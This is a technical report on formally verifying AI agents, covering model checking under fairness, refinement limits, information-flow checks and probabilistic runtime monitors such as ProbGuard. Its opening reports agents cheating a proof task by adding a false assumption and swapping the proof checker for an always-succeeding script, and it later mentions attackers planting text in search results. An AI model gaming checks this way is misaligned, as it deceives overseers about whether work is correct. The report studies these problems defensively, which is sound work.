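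Some AI agents also tried to cheat. One added a false assumption that made anything provable, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Cheng and colleagues therefore make the specification and the theorems read-only, and check each submitted proof in a fresh environment with the original tools.

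## Model checking over endless runs, and fairness assumptions

An LTL model checker can decide "eventually" properties because it searches the system's graph instead of comparing finite records. A system with finitely many states must repeat a state to run forever. So if any endless run violates a formula, some run that ends up repeating a loop forever also violates it, and a computer can find such a loop in finite time. For example, DEAF has a loop of searches, while the agents that search n times and then resolve the incident have no loop.

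### Negating the formula and searching for a loop

Murray describes the standard method:

1. Negate the formula, so that it describes the violations.
2. Build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the endless runs that satisfy the negated formula.
3. Combine the automaton with the system, so that they read and perform the same events.
4. Search the combination for a reachable loop that passes through an accepting state.

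The system satisfies the original formula if there is no such loop. Here is the alert agent with unlimited searches:

SEEKER = alert → GATHER
GATHER = search → GATHER ⊓ confirm → ticket → ask →
(approve → isolate → resolve → SEEKER □ deny → escalate → SEEKER)

SEEKER meets the closure requirement, because it does all its searching before it opens a ticket. Suppose a developer wants more, namely that the agent eventually closes every alert:

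G(alert ⇒ F(resolve ∨ escalate))

The negation is F(alert ∧ G ¬(resolve ∨ escalate)), which describes runs with an alert that the agent never resolves or escalates. The automaton for it resembles TESTER from the previous section. In its waiting state it reads any event. At an alert it can move to its accepting state, where it reads any event except resolve and escalate.

The combination has 19 reachable pairs of states, nine of them with the automaton in its accepting state. Those nine contain only one loop, between the state where the language model has not yet decided and the state where it has chosen to search again, so the counterexample is a run in which an alert is followed by endless searching.

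ProB returns a lasso (a path that leads into a loop) when a liveness property fails and a finite path when a safety property fails. If ordinary code limits the agent to three searches per alert, the loop disappears and the formula holds.

*Towards a Toolkit for Flexible and Efficient Verification under Fairness* (Sun, Liu and colleagues) treats a deadlock as a trivial loop in which the system idles forever, so deadlocks need no separate check, unlike in the LTL method for FDR. If the incident team can fall silent after the event *ask*, the checker finds that loop.

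A checker can find loops by dividing the graph into strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of states that can all reach one another. Every loop lies inside one component. ProB's *LTL Model Checking* describes such a search based on Tarjan's algorithm, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

### The cost of a formula

According to Grabmayer's *Model Checking*, an LTL check takes time at most proportional to |M| · 2^|φ|, where |M| is the size of the model and |φ| the length of the formula. For CTL the bound is only |M| · |φ|. The LTL problem is also PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely.

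LTL checking therefore has roughly the same complexity as a simple refinement check, linear in the size of the system and at worst exponential in the size of the requirement. Most requirements are short, so the size of the model usually limits a check. Formula length can also become a limit when formulas are long, usually because they include fairness assumptions.

### Weak and strong event fairness

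A developer might object that no real agent would search forever. A fairness assumption turns an objection like this into a formula, by excluding runs in which an event is possible often enough but stops happening. Murray defines two versions, each with one clause for every event e:

WEF = ⋀ₑ (F G available e ⇒ G F e)
SEF = ⋀ₑ (G F available e ⇒ G F e)

F G p means that p holds at every step from some point on, and G F p means that p holds infinitely often. Weak event fairness (WEF) requires an event to occur infinitely often if it is always available from some point on. Strong event fairness (SEF) requires this of any event that is available infinitely often, even with gaps. To check a property φ under strong fairness, the developer checks SEF ⇒ φ, so unfair runs no longer count as violations.

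Weak and strong fairness give different results for AGENT and "eventually resolve". Without a fairness assumption, AGENT fails this requirement because the incident team may deny every request. In such a run, approve is available after every ask but not at other times, so weak fairness permits the run and AGENT still fails. Strong fairness excludes the run, so AGENT passes. But the developer is then assuming that the team will eventually approve a request, which the team has not promised to do.

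### Why fairness does not make a language model choose

Murray uses a pair of processes to show what event fairness leaves open:

P = a → P □ b → P
Q = a → Q ⊓ b → Q

P always offers both events, so a run in which only a occurs is unfair under either assumption. In every fair run, b occurs infinitely often.

Q settles on one event before each step. If it settles on a every time, b is never available in a settled state, and fairness does not require an event to occur if it is never available. The run of endless a's is therefore fair, and Q does not satisfy "eventually b" under either assumption. Murray points out that a developer who works by refinement should expect this result. The process that only performs a is a refinement of Q, so Q can't guarantee b if its properties are to survive refinement.

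SEEKER chooses between searching again and confirming the machine, and this choice has the form of Q. The language model makes the choice internally, so event fairness doesn't rule out endless searching, and SEEKER fails the alert requirement even under strong fairness.

If a modeller writes □ instead of ⊓ in GATHER, the check succeeds instead of failing, even though the real agent hasn't changed. This is because confirm is then available before every search, which makes endless searching unfair. Using □ means assuming that something outside the language model can force the choice of confirm. This assumption is easy to overlook because the two versions have the same traces.

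Other definitions of fairness do constrain internal choices. *PAT*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, includes one called strong global fairness. Under this definition, a system that passes through a state infinitely often must take every step possible from that state, including internal steps, infinitely often. SEEKER passes through the undecided state before every search, so it would have to take the internal step towards confirm as well.

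| Assumption | Rules out endless searching, with □ in GATHER | Rules out endless searching, with ⊓ in GATHER | Forces an approval if requests keep coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak event fairness | yes | no | no |
| Strong event fairness | yes | no | yes |
| Strong global fairness | yes | yes | yes |

The last column applies when the model's environment chooses the answer, as it does for AGENT on its own. If the modeller adds TEAM, which makes an internal choice between approving and denying, event fairness no longer guarantees an approval.

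### No refinement check can replace the formula

The previous section's hiding check can test "eventually resolve" by turning an endless run without a resolve into a divergence. But Murray's Corollary 24 shows that no refinement check, in any standard CSP model that FDR might reasonably support, can express "eventually e" or "infinitely often e" under weak or strong event fairness, even if the system appears on both sides of the check.

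The proof uses a sequence of processes that approaches Q. The proof also needs another CSP operator, the timeout ▷. The process X ▷ Y may offer the events of X, but it can withdraw them at any moment and then behave as Y.

B₀ = a → B₀ ▷ b → B₀
Bₙ = a → Bₙ₋₁ ⊓ b → Bₙ₋₁ (for n > 0)

B₀ can perform a only before it settles, and whenever it settles, it offers b. Under Murray's definition, b is therefore always available, so it must eventually occur under fairness. Bₙ makes n free choices and then behaves like B₀, so it also satisfies "eventually b" under either assumption. Q, which makes free choices forever, does not satisfy this property.

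Now suppose that some check L(P) ⊑ R(P) expressed "eventually b" under fairness.

1. Q must fail the check, so R(Q) has some record r that L(Q) lacks.
2. Every record of Bₙ is also a record of Q, so L(Bₙ) lacks r too. Since Bₙ passes the check, R(Bₙ) must lack r as well.
3. The record r can't be a divergence. When P itself never diverges, the divergences of R(P) depend only on P's traces, and Q has the same traces as every Bₙ.
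4. So r is a finite observation, which depends on only finitely many records of Q. For a large enough n, Bₙ has all of those records, and R(Bₙ) has r. This contradicts step 2.

Lowe's proof relied on an endless trace that no finite record contains, and hiding can expose such a trace. Here even the endless traces are the same. To distinguish Q, a model must record an endless run together with what Q refused at every step, and none of the models FDR could support does this.

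Checking for the opposite property and inverting the answer doesn't help either. A check whose specification is independent of the system can express only refinement-closed properties, which every refinement of a system inherits. The opposite property, failing to guarantee b under fairness, isn't refinement-closed, because Q has it but the processes Bₙ, which refine Q, do not.

### Schedulers, language models and people

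When a check passes under a fairness assumption, the result can be trusted only as far as there is reason to believe the assumption, and that reason has to come from outside the model.

Fairness assumptions are easiest to justify when they concern a scheduler. Sun and colleagues describe fairness as an abstraction of a fair scheduler or of the relative speeds of processors, and they note that a random scheduler is strongly fair. If several copies of the alert agent share a server, a developer can read the scheduling code and confirm that it gives each copy a turn. The assumption that every copy keeps running is then a fact about the software, and it removes counterexamples in which one copy never moves again. ProB's *Mutual Exclusion (Fairness)* similarly defends fairness constraints as a way to discard behaviour that would be unrealistic in the eventual implementation.

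For a language model, the natural argument against endless searching is probabilistic. If every decision has at least a 1% chance of being "confirm", whatever came before, the chance of n searches in a row is at most 0.99ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so endless searching has probability zero.

The argument needs the words "whatever came before". Suppose the chance of confirm is a half at the first decision, a quarter at the second, an eighth at the third, and so on. Any single decision could still end the search, but the agent searches forever with a probability of about 29%. A language model's choice depends on its context, and a context with fifty searches in it might make another search more likely. Some sampling methods also give unlikely outputs a probability of exactly zero, and an attacker who plants text in the search results can influence every decision that follows. It is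 hard to see how a developer could establish a lower bound that holds in all these situations. (Probabilistic models, which a later section covers, at least make the assumed chances explicit.)

Even a justified fairness assumption doesn't limit how long the agent takes to reach confirm. If the agent has a constant 1% chance of reaching it at each decision, it needs 100 decisions on average. A cap on searches, enforced by ordinary code, makes the requirement true without any assumption about the language model, and I expect most developers would find it easier to justify.

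A human approver is harder still, because people go home, miss messages or decide not to answer. Like the hiding check, an LTL check of AGENT on its own assumes that somebody always answers, because the checker considers only runs that continue as long as some event is possible.

A similar problem arises in research on security protocols, where the standard attacker controls every message on the network. Williams, de Ruiter and Fokkink point out in *Model Checking under Fairness in ProB* that such an attacker can defeat any "eventually" property by delivering nothing. Protocols for the fair exchange of items therefore assume that some channels are resilient, meaning that they eventually deliver each message.

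Williams and colleagues also show that a careless model of the surroundings can make a check pass when it should fail. In their example, the sender transmits a number but the receiver accepts only a hash (a scrambled version) of it, so the two should never communicate. An older model of the attacker uses external choice, so the attacker cannot withhold any message it can construct. It therefore hashes the number and delivers the result, and the receiver's success signal occurs in every run. A model of an incident team that can never withhold an answer has the same flaw.

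The remedy is to let the team fall silent in the model and to state the assumption openly, as a premise about answers:

G(ask ⇒ F(approve ∨ deny)) ⇒ G(ticket ⇒ F(resolve ∨ escalate))

AGENT satisfies this formula even with a team that may never answer. Event fairness can't replace the premise, because a team that has internally decided to ignore a request makes neither answer available. The premise requires an answer but not an approval, so it is weaker than strong fairness over all events. A company can support the premise with a staffing rota, or make it unnecessary with a timeout that leads to escalate.

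### Tools that offer both methods

Writing fairness into the formula soon becomes impractical. Sun and colleagues measured how long SPIN took to build the automaton for a simple requirement with strong fairness conditions as premises. It took 30 seconds with three conditions, but 78 minutes and more than a gigabyte of memory with four. SEEKER has ten events, so SEF would add ten conditions. The measurements date from SPIN 4.3 on a Pentium 4, so they are weak evidence about the limits of current translators, but the translation is still exponential in the worst case.

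PAT (Process Analysis Toolkit), a model checker from the National University of Singapore, avoids the problem by building an automaton for the negated requirement alone. It then tests each strongly connected component for fairness:

- Under weak fairness, PAT discards a component if some event is possible in all of its states but never occurs within it.
- Under strong fairness for events, PAT removes the states where an event is possible that never occurs in the component, and searches what is left.
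- Under strong global fairness, PAT discards a component if any step leads out of it.

SEEKER's loop of searches passes the first two tests because every visible event possible in the loop also occurs in it, and some internal steps do too. It fails the third because one particular internal step leads out of the loop towards confirm.

In one comparison, PAT took 727 seconds to check a leader-election protocol with eight network nodes under weak fairness, while SPIN took 5,720. SPIN was faster on some small ring networks. PAT also found previously unknown bugs in an implementation of a leader-election protocol. Modeling only a few agents can miss failures that appear with more. For example, a protocol for passing a token around a ring met its requirement under weak fairness with three nodes but failed with more, because the counterexample needs at least four.

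PAT also lets a modeller attach fairness to individual events, and ProB has operators that do the same. A developer can then assume fairness for the events that a scheduler controls but not for the approve event. In an example from ProB's manual, eight philosophers share forks, and one particular philosopher is required to eat infinitely often. Without fairness, the requirement fails, and the check took 22 seconds. Under strong fairness, it holds, but the check took about three minutes, and ProB rejected 800 components as unfair.

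Neither tool's built-in fairness assumption quite matches Murray's. Both treat an event as possible even if the system offers it only before settling. A refinement may drop such an offer, so a result obtained this way may not hold for the refined system. Williams and colleagues therefore wrote Murray's version as an explicit ProB formula, and ProB gave the expected results for P, Q and B₀. The developer can then check an abstract model once and use refinement in the refusal traces model for every later version. This approach needs a longer formula, and each additional message adds another fairness condition, so Williams and colleagues list scaling as future work.

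mCRL2, from Eindhoven University of Technology, combines a process algebra with the modal mu-calculus, a logic more expressive than LTL or CTL. Groote and de Vink (2026), in *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2*, count FDR among the most similar formalisms but note that it lacks modal logic. Their most frequently used way of comparing two processes is bisimilarity, an equivalence that also takes into account which choices remain open at each point, though mCRL2 can check trace and failures refinement too.

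| Tool | Refinement | Temporal logic | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDR4 | traces, failures, failures-divergences | none built in | none built in |
| PAT | traces, failures, failures-divergences | LTL | weak, strong and strong global, or set per event |
| ProB | the same three, plus refusal traces | LTL and CTL | weak and strong, for all events or chosen ones |
| mCRL2 | traces and failures, plus bisimilarity | modal mu-calculus | written into the formula |

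For a team that already has CSP models for FDR, ProB requires the least rewriting, because it reads the same language. PAT is the better choice if the requirements depend heavily on fairness, but its language, CSP#, mixes CSP with variables and program code.

### Letting language models write the model

All these tools need a formal model of the system. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write it. A user describes a system in ordinary language and lists properties, each with the result that PAT should return. A planning model (OpenAI's o3-mini) extracts the constants, variables and actions, with the conditions for each action, and turns them into a line-by-line plan. A second language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) translates the plan into CSP#. Its prompt includes a syntax guide and a similar worked example.

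PAT then checks the properties. If a result differs from what the user expected, the counterexample goes back to the second model with a suggested repair, for up to five rounds. One counterexample showed a car's owner starting the engine and getting out before the car drove off with nobody in it. The suggested repair was to make driving conditional on the owner's position.

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on 40 systems with 133 properties, most of them from PAT's own library. All 40 CSP# models eventually gave every expected result, with a median time of 4.3 minutes per system. When a single language model wrote the CSP# directly, 37.5% to 52.5% of the systems gave every expected result, depending on the language model. Those language models were from early 2025, so current ones would probably do better without help. The method's success rate fell to 75% without the repair loop and to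 60% without the planning step.

In a study with 20 participants, those using PAT-Agent took an average of 13 minutes per task, compared with 17 for a group that could use any other resource, including language models. The PAT-Agent group's models gave the correct result for 97% of the reference properties, compared with 66% for the other group's models.

The 100% success rate shows that the models match the users' expectations, which is weaker than matching a real system. The repair loop changes the model until its results fit those expectations. This works for designing a new agent, provided the developer then builds the agent to match the final model. For an existing agent, it could hide the fault the check should find. Given a faithful model of HASTY and the approval rule, the loop would presumably add an approval condition to the isolate action, and the model would pass while the real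 agent kept isolating machines without approval.

The part of CSP# that Zuo and colleagues use also has external choice (□) but no internal choice. A language model's decision between search and confirm would most naturally be modelled as external choice, and a check under weak fairness would then pass an agent that can search forever.

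## Possibility, information flow and probability

A deadlock, a missed deadline or an endless search shows up in a single run of the agent. Simple refinement checks are poorly suited to three other properties, which depend on more than one run. The possibility requirement, that isolation can still follow any alert, depends on which other runs could have branched off. Whether an agent keeps a secret and how often it makes a mistake depend on many runs together.

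### Keeping an option open

A CTL checker tests AG(alert ⇒ EF isolate) by working backwards. It marks the states where isolate can come next, then every state with a step into a marked state, and continues until there are no more to mark. In AGENT, it first marks the state after approve and eventually marks all eight states, so the requirement holds.

An isolation that responds to a later alert can also satisfy the formula. The stronger formula AG(alert ⇒ EX E[¬alert U isolate]) requires that isolation be possible before the next alert, and AGENT satisfies this too.

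Now compare two simpler agents:

OPTION = alert → (isolate → OPTION ⊓ escalate → OPTION)
TIMID = alert → escalate → TIMID

OPTION satisfies both formulas and TIMID satisfies neither. TIMID still refines OPTION in every CSP model, because it only resolves OPTION's internal choice the same way each time. The possibility requirement is therefore not refinement-closed, but "Stop is always accepted" is, because a refinement never adds refusals.

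Therefore, no check of the form Spec ⊑ G(P), with a fixed specification, can express the possibility requirement. As Murray explains, CSP contexts preserve refinement, so if Q refines P, then G(Q) refines G(P). If OPTION passed such a check, TIMID would pass it too, whatever hiding, renaming or copying G contains.

This also limits what a finite model can show about a language model. A finite model that includes every choice the language model might make guarantees results about the real agent only for refinement-closed properties. In OPTION, the language model may isolate a machine, but if the real language model always escalates, the real agent is TIMID. A successful check of an EF formula shows that the design allows isolation, but the language model may never choose it.

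With the agent on the left, a refinement check can at least test whether isolation can ever happen:

P \ (Σ − {isolate}) ⊑T isolate → STOP

This succeeds exactly when some trace of P contains isolate. But it can't be extended to "after an alert, isolation remains possible", as another pair of agents shows:

LATE = alert → (isolate → STOP ⊓ escalate → STOP)
EARLY = (alert → isolate → STOP) ⊓ (alert → escalate → STOP)

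After the alert, LATE can still escalate or not, while EARLY may already be committed to escalating, so the CTL formula is true of LATE and false of EARLY. The two agents have identical records in the standard CSP models, so no refinement check can distinguish them, even one with the agent on both sides. ProB can distinguish them because its CTL checker searches the graph of states, but the modeller then has to place the choice at the point where the agent makes it. LATE is the more natural model for a language model that samples its answer after reading the alert.

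A developer might instead ask for a version that survives refinement, in which isolation must be possible for the agent and for every refinement of it. Murray calls this the refinement-closure of the property. It is close to what one would want for a language model, since it means roughly that no pattern of internal choices can rule isolation out. OPTION fails it because of TIMID. AGENT passes in the stable failures model, where its refinements must keep offering approve after ask. (In the traces model nothing passes, because STOP refines everything.)

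Murray's Corollary 25 shows that no refinement check, in any standard model that FDR might reasonably support, can express the refinement-closure of "b can occur". The proof reuses the processes Q and Bₙ from the fairness result. Q has a refinement that only ever performs a, so b cannot occur in that refinement. Each Bₙ makes only n free choices before it has to offer b whenever it settles, so b can occur in all its refinements. The rest of the proof is the same as for fairness.

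Readiness is often a workable substitute for possibility. The formula G(approve ⇒ X available isolate) requires the agent to offer isolation as soon as the team has approved it. The formula is refinement-closed and fits Lowe's bounded fragment. It also rejects an agent whose language model might drop an approved isolation, whereas the EF formula accepts such an agent.

### Is CTL equivalent to a kind of testing?

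Zhang's thesis, *Model Checking is Refinement* (2008), seems to contradict all this. It argues that every CTL formula has an equivalent set of failure-trace tests, and that every such test has an equivalent formula. Bruda, Singh and colleagues give a fuller version of the argument in *A Constructive Equivalence between Computation Tree Logic and Failure Trace Testing* (2019). Their failure traces are essentially what this report calls refusal traces.

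A test here is a process that runs alongside the system, takes part in the same events and ends in success or failure. It can contain a step, θ, which happens only if nothing else can. This lets the test react when the system refuses an event. A system "may" pass a test if at least one run succeeds and "must" pass it if all runs do.

The claimed equivalence concerns "may" testing, which checks whether a system has some particular behaviour. Adding behaviours to a system can therefore never make it fail a "may" test, whereas removing behaviours can never make it fail a refinement check. "Isolation can occur" suits "may" testing well because the test follows the system through any events and succeeds if it reaches isolate.

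Under the usual meaning of CTL, however, negation breaks the equivalence for systems that make internal choices, which include any agent with a language model. To negate a formula, Zhang swaps success and failure in its test and adds a success for the case where the system refuses to go on. After taking a coin, Lowe's vending machine VM2 internally selects tea or coffee. The test for "tea is available" succeeds in runs where VM2 has selected tea, and the test for the negation succeeds in runs where it has selected coffee. VM2 can therefore pass both tests, but a CTL formula and its negation can't both be true.

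One of Bruda and colleagues' two constructions changes the meaning of CTL. It can split a system's initial state into several, and "on all paths" then counts as true if all paths from just one of those states comply. The other construction keeps a single initial state but produces a much larger graph. Keeping a single initial state doesn't help with "may" testing, because extra behaviours still can't make a system fail such a test.

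Zhang also acknowledges that the tests built from CTL formulas can have infinitely many states. A CTL model checker is still the practical choice for a developer who wants to check a possibility requirement.

### Secrets and noninterference

Suppose the alert agent can read a confidential personnel file while it investigates, and also posts updates on a public status page. The company wants the page to reveal nothing about the file. No single run shows whether the page meets this requirement, because the update "no staff involved" is harmless if the agent would have posted it whatever the file contained.

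*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes noninterference, the classic form of this requirement. Removing the commands of users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance observe. Whether a run is acceptable depends on whether a matching run without those commands also exists, so noninterference is not a property of individual runs.

Clarkson and Schneider introduced hyperproperties to cover requirements that can't be checked one run at a time, such as limits on information flow. An ordinary property P is a set of runs, and a system whose set of runs is T satisfies P if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, in effect a list of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies H if T ∈ H. Every ordinary property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

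Refinement can turn a secure system into an insecure one. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. One refinement always outputs the secret. A similar pair in CSP, where secret?h reads a bit and calls it h, is:

VAGUE = secret?h → (show.0 → STOP ⊓ show.1 → STOP)
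LEAKY = secret?h → show.h → STOP

LEAKY refines VAGUE in every CSP model. This can seriously mislead someone modelling a language model. If they write that the language model "may post either update", they have written VAGUE, and the check finds no leak. But the real language model has just read the file, and its choice of update may depend on the file's contents.

Refinement preserves some definitions of security but not others. Generalized noninterference requires that, for any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. VAGUE satisfies this, but a refinement can remove the third run. Observational determinism requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to a public observer continue to look the same. Removing runs can't violate this, so refinement preserves it. VAGUE fails observational determinism, which is the safer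 result because the failure appears before anyone builds LEAKY.

### Checking secrecy by refinement

Murray lists several definitions of noninterference that refinement checks can express. One is Roscoe's "lazy independence", which reduces secrecy to determinism. The modeller lets an unpredictable process supply or withhold the secret inputs, hides those inputs, and checks whether the remaining system is deterministic. If a secret can affect what the public may do or see, the system can both accept and refuse some public event after the same public trace, and the check fails. If the check succeeds, the public view contains no internal choice that a refinement could resolve in a way that leaks a secret.

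The other approach is to run two copies of the system. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if k finite runs are always enough to show a violation. They proved that checking such a hyperproperty on a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies running in parallel. Observational determinism needs two copies. For the status page, the modeller gives both copies the same public inputs but lets their secrets differ, and a monitor performs the event *mismatch* if their updates differ. A trace check then only has to show that *mismatch* never occurs.

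LEAKY fails when one copy reads 0 and the other reads 1. VAGUE also fails, since the two copies can choose differently. An agent that always posts the same update passes. So does an agent that posts an update for one secret and nothing for the other, because the check does not count a missing update as a mismatch. The check must also compare refusals to catch that leak.

Running two copies takes a moderate amount of computation. Two copies of AGENT have 64 joint states. The check needs more copies if a leak is spread over more runs. For example, a system might store a secret in k shares and be required never to reveal all of them across all its runs. Each run might reveal only one share, so the check needs k copies, or 8ᵏ joint states for an agent of AGENT's size. If the rule has to hold for every k, no fixed number of copies is enough.

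Both methods reject visible randomness even if it has nothing to do with the secret. Clarkson and Schneider note that harmless nondeterminism can come from a scheduler, and in an agent it also comes from the sampling of words. An agent whose language model writes the status updates freely will therefore almost always fail. To pass, the updates would have to come from code or from a second language model that never receives the file, with any random choices fixed or modelled as public inputs. (Taint rules in agent plans try to keep the data apart in a similar way.)

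Ordinary temporal logic does not solve the problem. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) point out that formulas in LTL, CTL and their common extension CTL* can refer to only one path at a time. They therefore propose HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, whose formulas can name several paths and compare them. Observational determinism can then be written as a formula beginning "for all paths π and π′". A developer with an ordinary LTL checker can still use the two-copy method, because "mismatch never occurs" is an LTL formula about the combined system.

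### Which agent can cause an isolation?

When several agents work together, a company may want to know which of them has the authority to cause a particular outcome. For example, it may want to know whether an attacker who takes over the agent that reads incoming email can use that agent to cause a machine to be isolated.

Murray defines this by asking what would happen without the agent. Let A be the set of events in which the agent takes part, and let System|A be the system with all those events blocked. The agent causes the effect "e can occur" if e can occur in System but not in System|A. Non-causation is the opposite:

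EF e holds in System ⇒ EF e holds in System|A

Murray's example, with the events renamed, has a triage agent that can recommend an isolation and a response agent that can carry it out:

PAIR = recommend → isolate → STOP ⊓ isolate → STOP

If we block recommend, the response agent can still isolate the machine through the second branch, so the triage agent doesn't cause isolation to be possible. But PAIR has this refinement:

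RELAY = recommend → isolate → STOP

In RELAY, isolation happens only after a recommendation, so the triage agent now has the authority to cause isolation. Non-causation is therefore not refinement-closed, and by Murray's Corollary 27, no refinement check can express its refinement-closure either.

The refinement from PAIR to RELAY could happen without anyone changing the code. If the response agent uses a language model, the agent may in practice act only on recommendations, even though the model of the system allows it to act alone. An attacker who controls the triage agent would then have more influence than the analysis suggested.

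A developer can check Murray's definition by evaluating the CTL formula EF isolate twice, once on the system and once with the agent's events blocked. The approval rule is a more robust security requirement. If no isolation can happen without the incident team's approval, a hostile triage agent can't cause one by itself, and this stays true under refinement.

### How often something happens

A CSP process specifies which behaviours are possible but not how likely they are. OPTION could describe an agent that isolates a machine after one alert in a million or after all but one in a million. The two agents have the same traces, refusals and divergences, so every refinement check gives them the same result. A specification can forbid isolation or permit it, but it can't require that isolation follow at most 1% of alerts on average.

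Counting mistakes within each run doesn't solve this. A trace specification can allow at most one mistake in any hundred alerts, but an agent with a 1% chance of a mistake per alert will sometimes make two in a row. The agent would then fail the check even though its average rate is what the developer wanted.

Clarkson and Schneider give mean response time as a similar case. A requirement that the mean response time in each run be below one second is a property of individual runs. If the mean is taken over all runs instead, the requirement is a hyperproperty, because fast runs can make up for a slow one. This hyperproperty isn't refinement-closed, since a refinement may remove the fast runs and keep the slow ones.

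Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) addresses such requirements by replacing "on all paths" and "on some path" with a bound on probability. The formula P≥0.99[G ¬unsafe] is true in a state if a run starting there has at least a 99% probability of never becoming unsafe. The query P=?[G ¬unsafe] returns the probability itself. In its basic form, PCTL describes a Markov chain, a graph in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state.

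A PCTL property can also hold despite endless runs if those runs have probability zero. For a language model with a fixed chance of ending its search at every decision, AF confirm is false but P≥1[F confirm] is true.

For an agent that runs indefinitely, a probabilistic safety formula should cover a fixed number of steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of an unapproved isolation at each alert, independently of the others, its chance of handling 100 alerts with no unapproved isolation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it handles alerts forever, P=?[G ¬unsafe] is zero, and it would still be zero if the chance per alert were one in a billion.

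### Predicting violations with ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses PCTL to monitor agents as they run. A domain expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the household agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then estimates a Markov chain by counting steps between states in recorded runs. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps and turned the stove on at 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17%.

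A step that is missing from the recordings isn't necessarily impossible. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every step that the expert considers possible. If nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded steps from state i to state j, nᵢ the number of steps out of i, and kᵢ the number of possible next states, the estimate is:

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

While the agent runs, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, starting from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's prompt and lets it reconsider. For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the Markov chain and treats an expired countdown as an unsafe state. The specification for closing tickets uses a similar countdown.

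Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevents most unsafe outcomes largely because it prevents most of the work. An agent that does nothing passes every trace check for the same reason. Warning the language model is the better compromise because it leaves about a third of the original unsafe outcomes and four fifths of the completions.

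ProbGuard was also tested on a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios that ended in one. At θ = 0.7, the warning came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but the longest warning was 15.84 seconds and three of the seven came less than a second before the violation.

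The probabilities are rough estimates. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs. They calculate that for driving they would have needed 185 to 1,016 runs to be 95% confident that the error was at most ten percentage points. For the household tasks, a stronger guarantee that covers every CTL property would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even a ten-point error is large when the threshold is 0.9, since a true probability of 0.9 could be estimated as anything from 0.8 to 1.

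More recordings would not correct a poor choice of states. A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, but a language model responds to everything in its context. Two runs can match on all the expert's yes-or-no facts even though one contains an instruction an attacker planted ten steps earlier. The learned probability is an average over the runs the developers recorded.

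An attacker's moves have no fixed probabilities, so a Markov decision process can leave them as open choices and attach probabilities only to the other steps. PRISM can then compute the probability of staying safe against the worst possible sequence of moves. The developer would still need to estimate how the language model responds to each of the attacker's moves, including moves nobody has tried yet.

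## Published agent requirements sorted by the check they need

Researchers often write requirements for AI agents as temporal formulas, but many don't need a temporal-logic checker. For each requirement, a developer can look for the weakest check that suffices. A trace check is the weakest, followed by a stable-failures check. The hiding check and LTL model checking come next, because both can verify that something eventually happens. CTL model checking can also verify that something is possible.

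### The rules and forms in CaMeLoT

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules, S1 to S7, for an agent that works as a junior analyst in a security operations centre. They also defined the ten fixed forms that CaMeLoT uses for requirements it finds in a user's prompt. Each rule has one of these forms, so one table covers both. Here a and b are tools, and "a called" is a flag that becomes true when tool a runs.

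| Form and rules | Formula | Weakest sufficient check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence (S2: request approval before a strong action; S6: open a ticket before a strong action) | AG(b ⇒ a called) | trace | a call to b with no earlier a is a violation |
| Next-step prohibition (S5: no isolation right after a scan) | AG(a ⇒ AX ¬b) | trace | two events in a row show the violation |
| Absence after an event | AG(a ⇒ AG ¬b) | trace | any later b shows the violation |
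| Allowlist | AG ¬(any unlisted tool) | trace | one event shows the violation |
| Condition on a call (S7: never block an untrusted IP address) | AG(a ⇒ φ) | trace | the event can carry the fact φ as a label |
| Until (S1: confirm the machine before isolating it) | A[¬b U a called] | trace, if "until" is weak | the strong form also demands that a happen |
| Existence on all paths (S3: isolation must occur) | AF a | hiding check or LTL | no finite run rules out a later a |
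| Response (S4: resolve or escalate every ticket) | AG(a ⇒ AF b) | hiding check or LTL | no finite run rules out a later b |
| Existence | EF a | trace refinement with the agent on the left | the agent needs only one run that contains a |
| Enabled reachability | AG(a ⇒ EF b) | CTL | it depends on which futures are open after each a |

Four of the seven rules and five of the ten forms need only a trace check. S1 also needs only a trace check if its "until" is weak. The published test of S1 doesn't show whether the weak or strong reading is meant, because the unsafe plan isolates a machine before confirming it, which violates both.

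"Strong action" covers different tools in S2 and S6. In S2 it means isolating a machine, blocking an IP address or disabling an account. In S6 it means isolating a machine, escalating the incident or requesting approval. S6 alone would let the agent block an address without a ticket. The two rules together prevent this, because S2 requires an approval request before the block and S6 requires a ticket before the request.

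S3 (AF isolate) requires an isolation on every path, even though its scenario allows the agent to dismiss an alert as false. A plan that isolates the machine only if the evidence points to an intrusion fails, because one of its paths has no isolation. S3 makes sense only for tasks where the intrusion is already certain.

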